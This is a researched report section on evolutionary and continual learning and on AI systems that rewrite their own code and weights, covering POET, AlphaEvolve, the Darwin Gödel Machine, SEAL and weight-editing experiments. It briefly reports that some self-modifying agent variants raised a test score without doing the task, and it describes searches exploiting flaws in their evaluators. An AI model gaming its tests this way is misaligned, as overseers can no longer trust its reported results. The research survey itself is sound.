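Passing the test is weak evidence that a system is useful outside its own field. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of about the right strength, but everything it discovered was about Go.

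### POET evolves problems and solvers together

POET, introduced in 2019, creates new problems as well as solutions. It pairs simulated walkers with the terrains they have to cross, and evolves both:

1. It makes small changes to existing terrains, such as rougher ground or wider gaps.
2. It keeps new terrains that are challenging without being impossible and that differ from those it already has.
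3. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
4. From time to time it tries walkers on other terrains, and a walker that does better than the resident one takes its place.

The transfers in step 4 let one terrain serve as a stepping stone to another. A walker that crosses flat ground in a crouching shuffle may never find a better gait, because every small change makes it slower. If it moves to terrain with obstacles and has to stand upright to get over them, it can then return to flat ground and do better. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's walkers eventually crossed terrains that training on them directly could not solve.

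POET meets both conditions for a while. Random changes make the terrains novel, and because each change is small, you can roughly predict what a terrain looks like from its ancestors. But the code that describes terrains allows only certain features, so nothing new can appear once the walkers can cross every terrain it can describe.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Random changes work for weights and terrains because a small change usually has a small effect. Changing a few characters of a computer program at random usually stops it from running, but a language model can propose changes that make sense as code. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used this idea to evolve short functions, and AlphaEvolve extended it to whole codebases with many files, as *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes.

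A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows. The system puts earlier programs from its database into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the code. The system runs the new programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct ones go into the database as possible parents for later programs. Islands and MAP-Elites keep the database varied, using features such as program length.

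Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, and a faster matrix multiplication routine that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists circuit design and compiler-generated code as uses. Google put the system on general sale to its cloud customers in July 2026, at prices that depend on the size of the task and the length of the search, according to Zhong Junbo (2026) of the Chinese technology site IT168.

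Other groups have since built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. These systems differ mainly in how they store programs and choose parents. According to *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026), ShinkaEvolve replaces the fixed grid with weighted sampling and rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones. Two others, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, also train the language model during the search.

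No common test ranks the 2026 systems, but TGR-EvoDAG has some of the strongest evidence because Tencent tested its results on real users. *TGR-EvoDAG* (Li, 2026) describes a search that redesigns a complete three-stage recommendation system, which turns items into codes, trains a model on the codes, and then adjusts the model to users' preferences. A better code can lower the final score until the later stages have adapted to it, just as the new tool did for the 18-point agent. The search therefore keeps several branches going, merges useful changes from different branches, and adapts the later stages before it judges an early change. It also takes into account that some stages need far more resources to retrain than others.

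On public Amazon data, the evolved system improved on the strongest rival by up to 37.4%. On one of Tencent's commercial platforms, its first recommendation was right 12.16% more often in tests on recorded data, and real users' click rate rose by 0.40%. Accuracy and click rate are different measures, so these two gains aren't directly comparable. But click rate, the measure that matters to the business, improved far less than the scores that the search could compute quickly.

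### Cost, scorers and staying power

Evolutionary search takes a lot of time or computing power when each test does, because most variants fail and the search can only identify the failures by testing them. Checking a circle packing is quick, which helps explain how ten records could cost $28. Tencent's search had to retrain parts of a large model, and POET ran for billions of simulated steps. A drug or a change to a school curriculum would take far longer to test, and more computing power would not speed that up much. The language model itself is becoming less of an obstacle, since CodeEvolve got its results with models whose weights anyone can download.

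The dependence on a scorer is harder to overcome. A search optimises the evaluator's score, even where the score is wrong. If an evaluator for circle packing ignores overlaps smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, the search will tend to find arrangements in which every circle overlaps by just under that amount. The circle-packing project used a separate program to verify its solutions, which is easy in geometry. In other fields, people often don't know in advance what the evaluator should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. That work is part of the discovery, so the machine shouldn't get all the credit for the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) also names the quality of feedback as a central limit on self-improving systems.

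Longer searches can still produce better results. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes a system that designs machine-learning programs for past data-science competitions. Late in a 12-hour search, it was still overtaking more human competitors, long after the system it was compared with had levelled off. But 12 hours of progress towards a fixed goal is far from open-ended. AlphaEvolve's goal is fixed too, and when it reaches the goal, a person has to choose the next problem.

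No artificial system has yet stayed open-ended across a wide range of subjects. The best documented attempt outside board games is AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, which the system ordered by how much the agent could learn from them. Hughes and colleagues report that its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the world's limited variety and the size of the agent's network, and expect that with ten times as much computation AdA would have stopped being open-ended. A plateau can show that a system is no longer open-ended, but a system that is still progressing could always plateau later.

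Language models remove one of these limits, since they can write new tasks and programs in any subject that people have written about. But they may add another, because *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) finds that fully autonomous research agents explore a narrow range of ideas and tend to pursue the next small improvement, which is how the search lost the 18-point agent. Ha's system can run by itself or alongside researchers who supply ideas and direction. For now, the most convincing open-ended process is human science and technology, which Hughes and colleagues start from and in which AI systems increasingly take part.

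## How do continual and evolutionary learning differ, and can they be combined?

In their typical forms, continual and evolutionary learning compare as follows:

| | Continual learning | Evolutionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One system, again and again | A population of variants, most of which the search discards |
| Signal | Usually an error or reward for each example or attempt | One score for each whole variant |
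| Where the past is kept | Weights, notes and skill files | An archive, and the changes that later variants inherit |
| Typical failure | Losing old skills, or the ability to learn new ones | Exploiting flaws in the scorer, or getting stuck on one design |
| Main cost | Protecting old skills and checking updates | Testing many variants that fail |
| Where it runs | Partly in live products, such as Claude Code and Cursor's Composer | Mostly in the laboratory, with products using the winning result |

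In ordinary training, each example gives a separate correction for every weight. Evolution strategies, which change weights with random noise, get only one score per variant. Two variants that each solve 120 of 200 problems get the same score, even if they solve different ones. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost detail by tracking what share of the variants solves each problem. But a search that needs only a score can also improve things that have no gradient, such as program code.

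An archive preserves earlier variants exactly, but it doesn't combine their skills. If one stored agent is good at finance and another at biology, there is still no agent that is good at both.

There are two main ways to combine the approaches. An evolutionary method can update a single model that keeps learning, or evolution can design the learner.

### Do models tuned by evolution strategies forget more?

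Evolution strategies could suit a continual learner because they keep one central model and need less computer memory than training with gradients. However, they may forget more than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Abdi and colleagues found that they do, but Ba and colleagues disputed this.

Models trained on tasks in sequence forgot more with evolution strategies than with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and then on three other tasks. Its Countdown score fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with evolution strategies but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 74.5% to 64.9% with evolution strategies, averaged over three runs that varied widely, and stayed at about 70% with GRPO. These runs used only 100 updates per task, so short training doesn't reliably prevent forgetting.

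The likely cause is how far and how widely the weights move. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, whereas evolution strategies changed most of them. Hoy and colleagues also found that training on one task with evolution strategies shifted the model's answers on the other tasks 53% as much as on the trained task, compared with 23% for GRPO, again with wide variation between runs. Moving the weights in GRPO's direction damaged general abilities more than moving them the same distance in the direction evolution strategies took, but GRPO moved them far less.

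Large changes to the weights can also be fairly harmless. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. Three models trained on school mathematics were then tested on five other tasks, with one attempt per question. With evolution strategies, their average scores were at most half a point below the original models' scores, and with GRPO they were about a point higher. With 32 attempts per question, evolution strategies again did better than GRPO. But each model trained on only one subject, and Ba and colleagues warn that abilities may survive less consistently over repeated updates. Hoy and colleagues' task sequences are the more relevant test for a product that keeps learning, and in those GRPO preserved performance on earlier tasks better.

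### Learning from a population's vote

A population can also provide the training signal when nobody knows the right answers. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, use it this way:

1. The system adds small random changes to the current model's weights, typically making 16 variants.
2. Each variant answers the same question, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. It skips questions on which no two variants agree or nearly all do.
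3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that matched the vote and less likely to produce the others.
4. After ten questions, the system makes new variants from the updated model.

This approach uses variation, as evolution does, but not selection, because no variant becomes a parent. The variants make different mistakes, so their vote is less likely to repeat one model's errors. If one model supplied all the votes, its errors would feed back into its own training.

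A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 28.1% on nine tests before training and 37.0% afterwards, compared with 31.7% for the best rival method. When it learned mathematics, general knowledge and medicine in turn, it kept more of the earlier subjects than it did with rival methods. However, its mathematics score rose to about 45% and then fell to 27% while it was still training on mathematics. Hao and colleagues suggest that wrong votes came to dominate once fewer useful lessons were left. Larger batches made training steadier, but the score then reached only about 10%. They ran the three-subject sequence only on this small model, so the results are weak evidence about the models that companies deploy.

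### Evolution as the outer loop

The main way to combine the two is to run continual learning inside an evolutionary loop. The slow outer loop proposes designs for a learner, and a fast inner loop lets each learner gain experience. The outer loop then scores each learner on how well it does after learning, so it can favour a design that starts badly but improves quickly.

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed how much learning can help evolution, even when children inherit nothing their parents learned. They simulated organisms with 20 possible brain connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings was useful, and an organism with 19 connections right did no better than one with none. Evolution without learning therefore had no partial progress to build on.

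Each connection had its own gene. A gene of 1 fixed the connection correctly, a 0 fixed it wrongly, and a ? left it open. An organism had up to 1,000 tries at setting its open connections at random, and it stopped if it found the right combination. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the formula for its fitness, which determined its chance of becoming a parent:

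fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g / 1,000)

Here g is the number of tries an organism took to succeed. An organism that never succeeded had a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections right had a fitness of 20. With five open connections, each try has a 1 in 32 chance of success, so success takes 32 tries on average.

| Genes | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 right | 20 |
| 15 right, 5 open | 19.4 |
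| 10 right, 10 open | 7.9 |
| 19 right, 1 wrong | 1 |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning helped evolution find the one correct combination of genes by favoring organisms that had part of it and could learn the rest. Without learning, the search never solved the problem. At the start, half the genes were open to learning, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong, so about 3 in 1,000 organisms had no wrong genes. These organisms had some chance of learning the correct settings for their open genes, and those that succeeded were more likely to become parents. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations.

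Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms make 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so that guessing would take. But together those organisms could make up to 20 million tries. The saving therefore depends on a try taking much less effort than producing a new organism, as Hinton and Nowlan argue it does in nature.

The simulation is also a famous illustration of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that earlier generations had to learn becomes innate. In Houghton's account, though, about 45% of the genes stayed open. Learning settles the last few connections so quickly that fixing them in the genes brings little benefit, as the small gap between 19.4 and 20 shows. Fontanari and Santos argue that the original runs showed only that evolution favours the ability to learn. They ran the simulation until every organism had the same genes. With learning, all 20 genes were correct at the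 end of 16.7% of runs. Without it, they estimate that this would happen in only about 9 in 100 million runs. Learning therefore helped make the behaviour innate, though this usually took about 2,000 generations.

### What the next generation inherits

Software can also pass what a parent has learned to its children, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. For example, a child agent could start with its parent's trained weights or notes. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) found that adding learning consistently improved evolutionary search, whether or not children inherited the results. They also proved that inheriting the results isn't always an advantage. On one family of problems, raising a certain parameter greatly slowed both Lamarckian search and search without learning, but it did not slow search in which parents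 learned and passed on only their original genes.

Agents can also inherit knowledge from agents that run on a different model. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents explored the video game Minecraft and shared what they learned. A new group running on a different language model survived better and explored further when it received this knowledge.

### Evolved memory designs

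Nested loops can also help reduce forgetting. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) trained one network to control how a second network learned. The first network multiplies the second's internal signals by numbers that depend on the input. When a signal is multiplied by a number close to zero, it has little effect on the answer, and training barely changes the weights that produce it.

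*Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) describes the two loops. In the inner loop, the controlling network stays fixed while the other network learns new material. The outer loop adjusts both networks so that the next round of learning goes better. The system learned 600 classes of images in sequence, over more than 9,000 updates, without catastrophic forgetting. Its outer loop used gradients instead of evolution, so it had to calculate how each inner update affected the final result.

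An agent's memory program has no such gradient, but a search can still score it. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, searched for better programs in four steps:

1. GPT-5 receives up to five earlier designs from an archive. The sampling favours designs that scored well and that it has chosen less often.
2. GPT-5 studies their code and results and writes new designs. Each has one function for storing experience and another for retrieving it.
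3. An agent running on a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, uses each design to collect memories from one set of tasks. It then attempts another set with the memory fixed, and its success rate is the design's score.
4. The new designs go into the archive, including those with low scores.

Eleven rounds produced 43 designs. The table shows average success in four text-based games on tasks that the search had not used.

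| Memory design | GPT-5-nano (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.1 |
| Best of four hand-made designs | 8.6 | 48.6 |
| Best evolved design for each game | 12.3 | 53.9 |

The gain carried over to GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that the search had not used. The evolved designs also differed sensibly between games, storing room layouts when the game was about finding and using objects, and strategies when the puzzles were harder. With GPT-5-mini, however, one hand-made design beat the evolved one on a puzzle game by 38.0% to 33.3%.

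Xiong and colleagues also ran a search that always built on the best design so far. In a game of household tasks, the design it found scored 77.1% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 87.1% for the search that also built on weaker designs. With GPT-5-nano, the gap was only half a point. These results support keeping an archive, but they come from a single game.

The outer loop stops before the agent is deployed. The agent can keep adding memories, but how it learns no longer changes. Xiong and colleagues would like the design to keep changing during use, but testing each new design takes more attempts than their computing budget allows. *MemEvolve* (2025) partly achieves this by evolving the agent's stored experience and its memory program together.

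Repairing an existing design could take fewer resources than writing new ones. *MemScope* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the faulty part of a memory program and edits only that. It reached 86.67% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, with access to full records of the agent's actions and the contents of its memory, but 63.33% with only a summary of what had happened. On another test, repairs raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 55 with one model and from 50 to 53 with another.

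The choice of score affects what evolves. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) reports that when accuracy was the only goal, the search kept adding operations that made memory much more expensive for slight gains in accuracy. The score can also include cost.

### Clune and Sutton on the route to general AI

Jeff Clune, a co-author of the memory-design study, sees nested loops as a possible route to general AI. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn how to produce general AI, as an alternative to the "manual AI approach". The algorithm would learn the system's architecture and learning algorithm, and generate the environments in which the system learns. The precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. Clune argues that either approach could succeed first and that both are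 worth pursuing.

Richard Sutton's approach relies on the experience of a single agent. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he presented learning from experience during use as the key to superintelligence (The Tech, 2026). He has called large language models a "dead end" for that purpose, though he also credited them with roughly a quarter of intelligence on Sequoia Capital's podcast.

Sutton's proposed design, Oak, would start with no specific knowledge of the world, according to The Decoder. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent in which every component keeps learning. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent learns to adjust. To build abstract knowledge, the agent chooses a feature of its experience and sets itself a task based on that feature. It then learns to do the task, learns to predict the result, and uses the prediction to plan.

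Clune and Sutton both want to replace hand design with learning. Oak includes a form of learning to learn, since it adjusts its own step sizes. The two researchers differ on whether a population of designs is needed. Sutton would also object to the evolved memory designs because frozen language models both write and use them. But those designs have produced measured gains, while Oak is still largely a plan that draws on separate lines of research.

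Hinton and Nowlan's work suggests that evolutionary and continual learning could complement each other. Evolution can build in what stays the same from one generation to the next, while learning during life deals with what nobody could predict. Sutton argues that the world is too complex to learn in advance, which makes lifelong learning essential but doesn't rule out evolving the learner.

Time is a bigger obstacle for Clune's route. An outer loop can't score a learner until the learner has had time to learn, which is practical in short text games. If the goal is an agent that improves over a year of work, testing 43 designs for a year each would take 43 agent-years. Running the tests in parallel would shorten the wait, but each generation would still take a year.

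## Which parts of its own code and training can an AI system already change?

Existing AI systems can change the code around a model, the data the model trains on, its weights, and parts of the research that produces new models. People still set something in each case, usually the goal, the test used to judge changes, the base model or the computing budget. When a system improves itself, one good change can make it better at finding the next. In Xiong and colleagues' search for memory designs, by contrast, GPT-5 wrote programs for a smaller model to use, and none of them changed GPT-5.

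### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of the program works on its task, and another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and goal. If the search proves that switching to new code would serve the goal better than keeping the old code and searching further, the machine switches. It can also replace the proof searcher, which is part of the code.

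If the goal rewards speed, a sorting routine that always gives the same output in fewer steps is provably better, but most useful changes to an AI agent are harder to judge. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool should help, but if it was designed for one setup, it can confuse an agent that works with another. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and the task, and the Gödel machine has remained a theory because nobody can derive that from axioms.

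### Tests in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof and tries each change out. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple coding agent. It consisted of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent's job was to write and repair software, and because its own scaffold is software, it could work on that as well. Each round goes as follows:

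1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

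An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version of the rule, each agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets 0.4/4, or 0.1, while one that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.2, so it is twice as likely to be picked. No agent's chance falls to zero, so the search can return to any design in the archive. The search needed this ability because the line of descent that led to the best agent included two steps, in rounds 4 and 56, at which the new agent scored lower than its parent.

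Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix problems that people reported in open-source software, and Polyglot asks it to write programs in several languages. The table also shows how the evolved agents did with models and tests that their own search had not used.

| Test | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
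| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |

The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that were used to guide the search, but 30.7% on the full test. Such a gap is normal when a search picks the best of many agents on a small, noisy test. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of the tasks, so they may be slightly high, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points. The gains with other models are good evidence that the search found generally useful features.

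The features let the agents view a file by line numbers, replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a problem, then ask a model to choose the best. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped build the system, adds that the agents kept a history of what they had tried and why it had failed. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent that people had designed, but not as well as the leading closed ones. Some variants raised a score without doing the task it was meant to measure.

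Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents got better at improving agents or only at coding. In one control run, the original agent made every change, so its descendants could become better coders but never modified other agents. Scores rose early and then flattened well below those of the full system. In a second control run, the system had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. This run also ended with lower scores than the full system.

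The first control is the strongest evidence that earlier changes helped the agents make better later ones. This inference assumes that an agent's coding score is a good measure of its ability to rewrite its own code, which is plausible because rewriting its code is also a coding task. The score was a less direct measure on Polyglot, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the changes but o3-mini did the test tasks.

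One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model usage fees. The system ran two rounds at a time, and each pair took about eight hours on average. People chose the tests, the time limits, and the isolated environment in which the agents ran. The agents could not change the model's weights, the archive, or the rule for choosing parents. The frozen model also limited how far the search could go, because the scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do. Zhang and colleagues would like later versions to rewrite their own training scripts, which would remove that limit but cost much more.

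### Related systems that change more of the process

Several other systems change a part that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed or used only between tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes three:

- Gödel Agent (2024), which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes its own code while it is running.
- Live-SWE-Agent (2025) extends its scaffold, mainly by making new tools, while it works on a software problem. It doesn't need a separate search beforehand.
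- The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) has a different way of judging agents. It looks at an agent together with its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade.

The change in the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a weakness in the original rule for choosing parents. Suppose agent A solves 40 of 100 tasks and its children solve about 38, while agent B solves 30 and its children solve 45. A rule based on an agent's own score favours A, but B is the better ancestor. However, the search has little information about a new agent's descendants until it has produced and tested some.

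Hyperagents (2026) also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), which reports gains in several fields. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a program that can change any part of itself. But it lacks the guarantee of his Gödel machine, which could safely replace its own proof searcher because it would first prove that the replacement was better. A system that relies on tests can adopt a worse way of making changes, and the problem may become apparent only many rounds later, when its descendants have stopped improving. The test score also still has to come from outside the system.

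### Training data and update instructions

A model can influence its own weights by writing the material it trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) describes a method for this called SEAL. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the step size. It learns to write good self-edits through two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit about it. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the self-edit might rephrase those facts and add that work began in 1924. A program then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

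The outer loop uses reinforcement learning, and the reward is the updated model's score on those questions, so a self-edit that reads well but teaches the model little gets a low reward.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. When the model had to answer without the passage in its context window, its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Training data the model wrote itself also worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This suggests that a model can learn to write the text it needs for its own training, which is a different skill from writing the best summary. But the model still got more than half the questions wrong, even though it had just trained on the passages.

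The method also takes a lot of computation, because the only way to score a self-edit is to train the model on it. If the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, one round of the outer loop takes 250 short training runs. A company could do that while developing a model, but would find it harder to justify for each document a user uploads.

People set most of SEAL's learning process in advance. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including one that collects data or improves the scaffold. In SEAL, the model can choose only the training data and settings for a fixed update procedure, so it can't invent a new way of learning. People also supply the passages and the questions.

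### Editing another model's weights

A system can also change weights without training. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model. They asked it to improve the model's mathematics but didn't allow it to run any training. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

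The small model was known to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and on 93% of the MATH-500 problems it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) uses Astra's published logs to explain the repair. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that loops. It ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the model's internal activity as 1,024 numbers for each token. It then subtracted the average for the useful texts from the average for the looping ones. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction u in which the activity shifts when the model loops.

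Each layer adds to this activity, and a column of the layer's weights, w, holds what one of its units contributes. Astra changed columns by the rule

new w = w − α × (u · w) × u

where u · w measures how far the column points along u. Take a case with two numbers instead of 1,024, where u is (1, 0) and w is (2, 1), so that u · w is 2. With α = 1, the new column is (0, 1), which no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6, it is (−10, 1), which pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it used to push it in.

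Astra settled on two layers and tried different versions of the edit on practice problems. With a random direction in place of u, the model got only 12.5% of them right. With u itself, the results were:

| Columns edited | α | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9 |
| All | 1 | 33 |
| All | 2 | 43 |
| All | 3 | 48 |
| The 64 in each layer that contributed most to looping | 6 | 55 |

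The last version, which covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, became the final edit. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

Replying the next day, Goedecke (2026) argued in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the small model had one specific fault and was not bad at mathematics. Goedecke argued that a competent researcher would have fixed the fault the same way, by comparing looping and normal text and cutting back the weights responsible. The reply compares editing weights directly to changing a finished program's machine code by hand. Goedecke considers this an impressive trick, but thinks training is still the best way to change a model, just as editing source code is still the best way to change a program.

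The experiments support Goedecke on the first point. Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*). Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of test runs and that the results were erratic. With 50 runs of the small model, Astra raised the MATH-500 score to 48.1%, but with 25 runs the score reached only 14.1%.

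Barry went further and replaced most of Astra's search with a standard optimisation problem. Let v be the list of changes along u, one for each column, and h the activity of the matching units at one token. The problem is to

minimise Σ|v|, subject to v · h ≤ −δ at looping tokens and |v · h| ≤ ε at useful ones

It finds the smallest edit that pushes looping text away from u by at least δ while moving useful text by no more than ε. Astra had taken about eight hours to find the amounts and columns for its edit. Barry's program needed a couple of runs of about a minute each, and its edit changed an eighth as many weights. The edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. When a simple repetition detector supplied the direction as well, the score was 47.8%.

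However, Barry already knew what was wrong with the model and which layers to edit. Astra started with a vague request and found the fault, the direction and a working repair in about ten hours. Even if a competent researcher could have taken every step, a system that takes them all without help can do a small piece of AI research. This result is more relevant to automated research than to whether editing will replace training.

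Astra can also write a small network from scratch. Maier reports that its network for the video game Breakout scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for one that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Astra designed a simple program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then expressed that program as weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) confirmed that the network behaves like a program. Two models translated it back into Python code that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. This method needs a task that someone can write as a program, so it doesn't apply to most of the tasks people train networks for.

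*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports the same boundary in a larger test. Astra solved 1,218 of 1,461 problems involving networks' weights (83%), including all 448 that could be answered from the weights alone. Nearly all its failures involved trained weights that the researchers graded on new, real data. In the failures the researchers examined, Astra had relied on false assumptions without checking them. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so this weakness may be temporary.

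In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, people chose the model to repair, the goal and the practice problems, and allowed at most 50 test runs. Astra's own weights did not change.

### Editing its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could edit its own weights without training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to a copy of its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session that blocked any form of training. In each session, the model could run the copy up to 20 times, for example to compare answers with and without an edit. It could then submit an edit or withdraw it.

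In the main experiment, an outside program also checked each edit once on practice problems that the model couldn't see. Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. Some of the original model's unfinished answers were also loops, including one that repeated a sentence 549 times. So this edit, like Astra's, seems to have helped mainly by letting the model finish its answers.

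Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over the sessions, but three unrelated edits of different quality would come in order from worst to best one time in six by chance. The experiment shows that a model can improve itself once, but not whether the improved model would be better at making the next edit.

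In a second experiment, the model had to repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one grid of weights with strong noise, and they told the model only that some values were wrong. The model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each grid. This ratio was 1,397 in one grid and at most 162 in the others. The model then capped the extreme values in the grid with the highest ratio and in 19 others. The table shows percentage scores on new problems for models of four sizes from the same family.

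| Parameters | Editing its own weights | Undamaged | Damaged copy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | made no edit | 9.0 | 0.0 | made no edit |
| 4 billion | withdrew its edits | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 billion | 47.5 before, 0.0 after | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 27 billion | 57.2 before, 58.3 after | 58.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 |

The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six image tests, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. On the mathematics problems, capping only the faulty grid would have brought the copy back to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes did harm. The fault was conspicuous because weaker noise hadn't broken the model. The undamaged model also did the repairing, so Fan and colleagues' comparison with an injured animal healing itself is somewhat generous.

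Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears only in large models. The smaller models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest measured its own activity and acted on its test results. In the self-editing experiment, however, the largest model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the smaller ones. It succeeded after the researchers lowered its limit on practice answers from 16,384 tokens to 4,096, which left time for more tests. The repair experiment is therefore the fairer comparison, and only the largest model succeeded in it.

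*Self-WSP* (2026) casts doubt on a size threshold. In this study, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model with the looping fault, edited its own weights. Its accuracy rose about fivefold on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and more than threefold on MATH-500, sometimes after it changed only a handful of weights. A model with such a large and accessible fault may be easier to improve. The edited model then proposed the next edit, which makes this a more direct test of self-improvement than Fan and colleagues' separate sessions. It also showed a risk of self-improvement, since many of the edits that the model kept made it worse.

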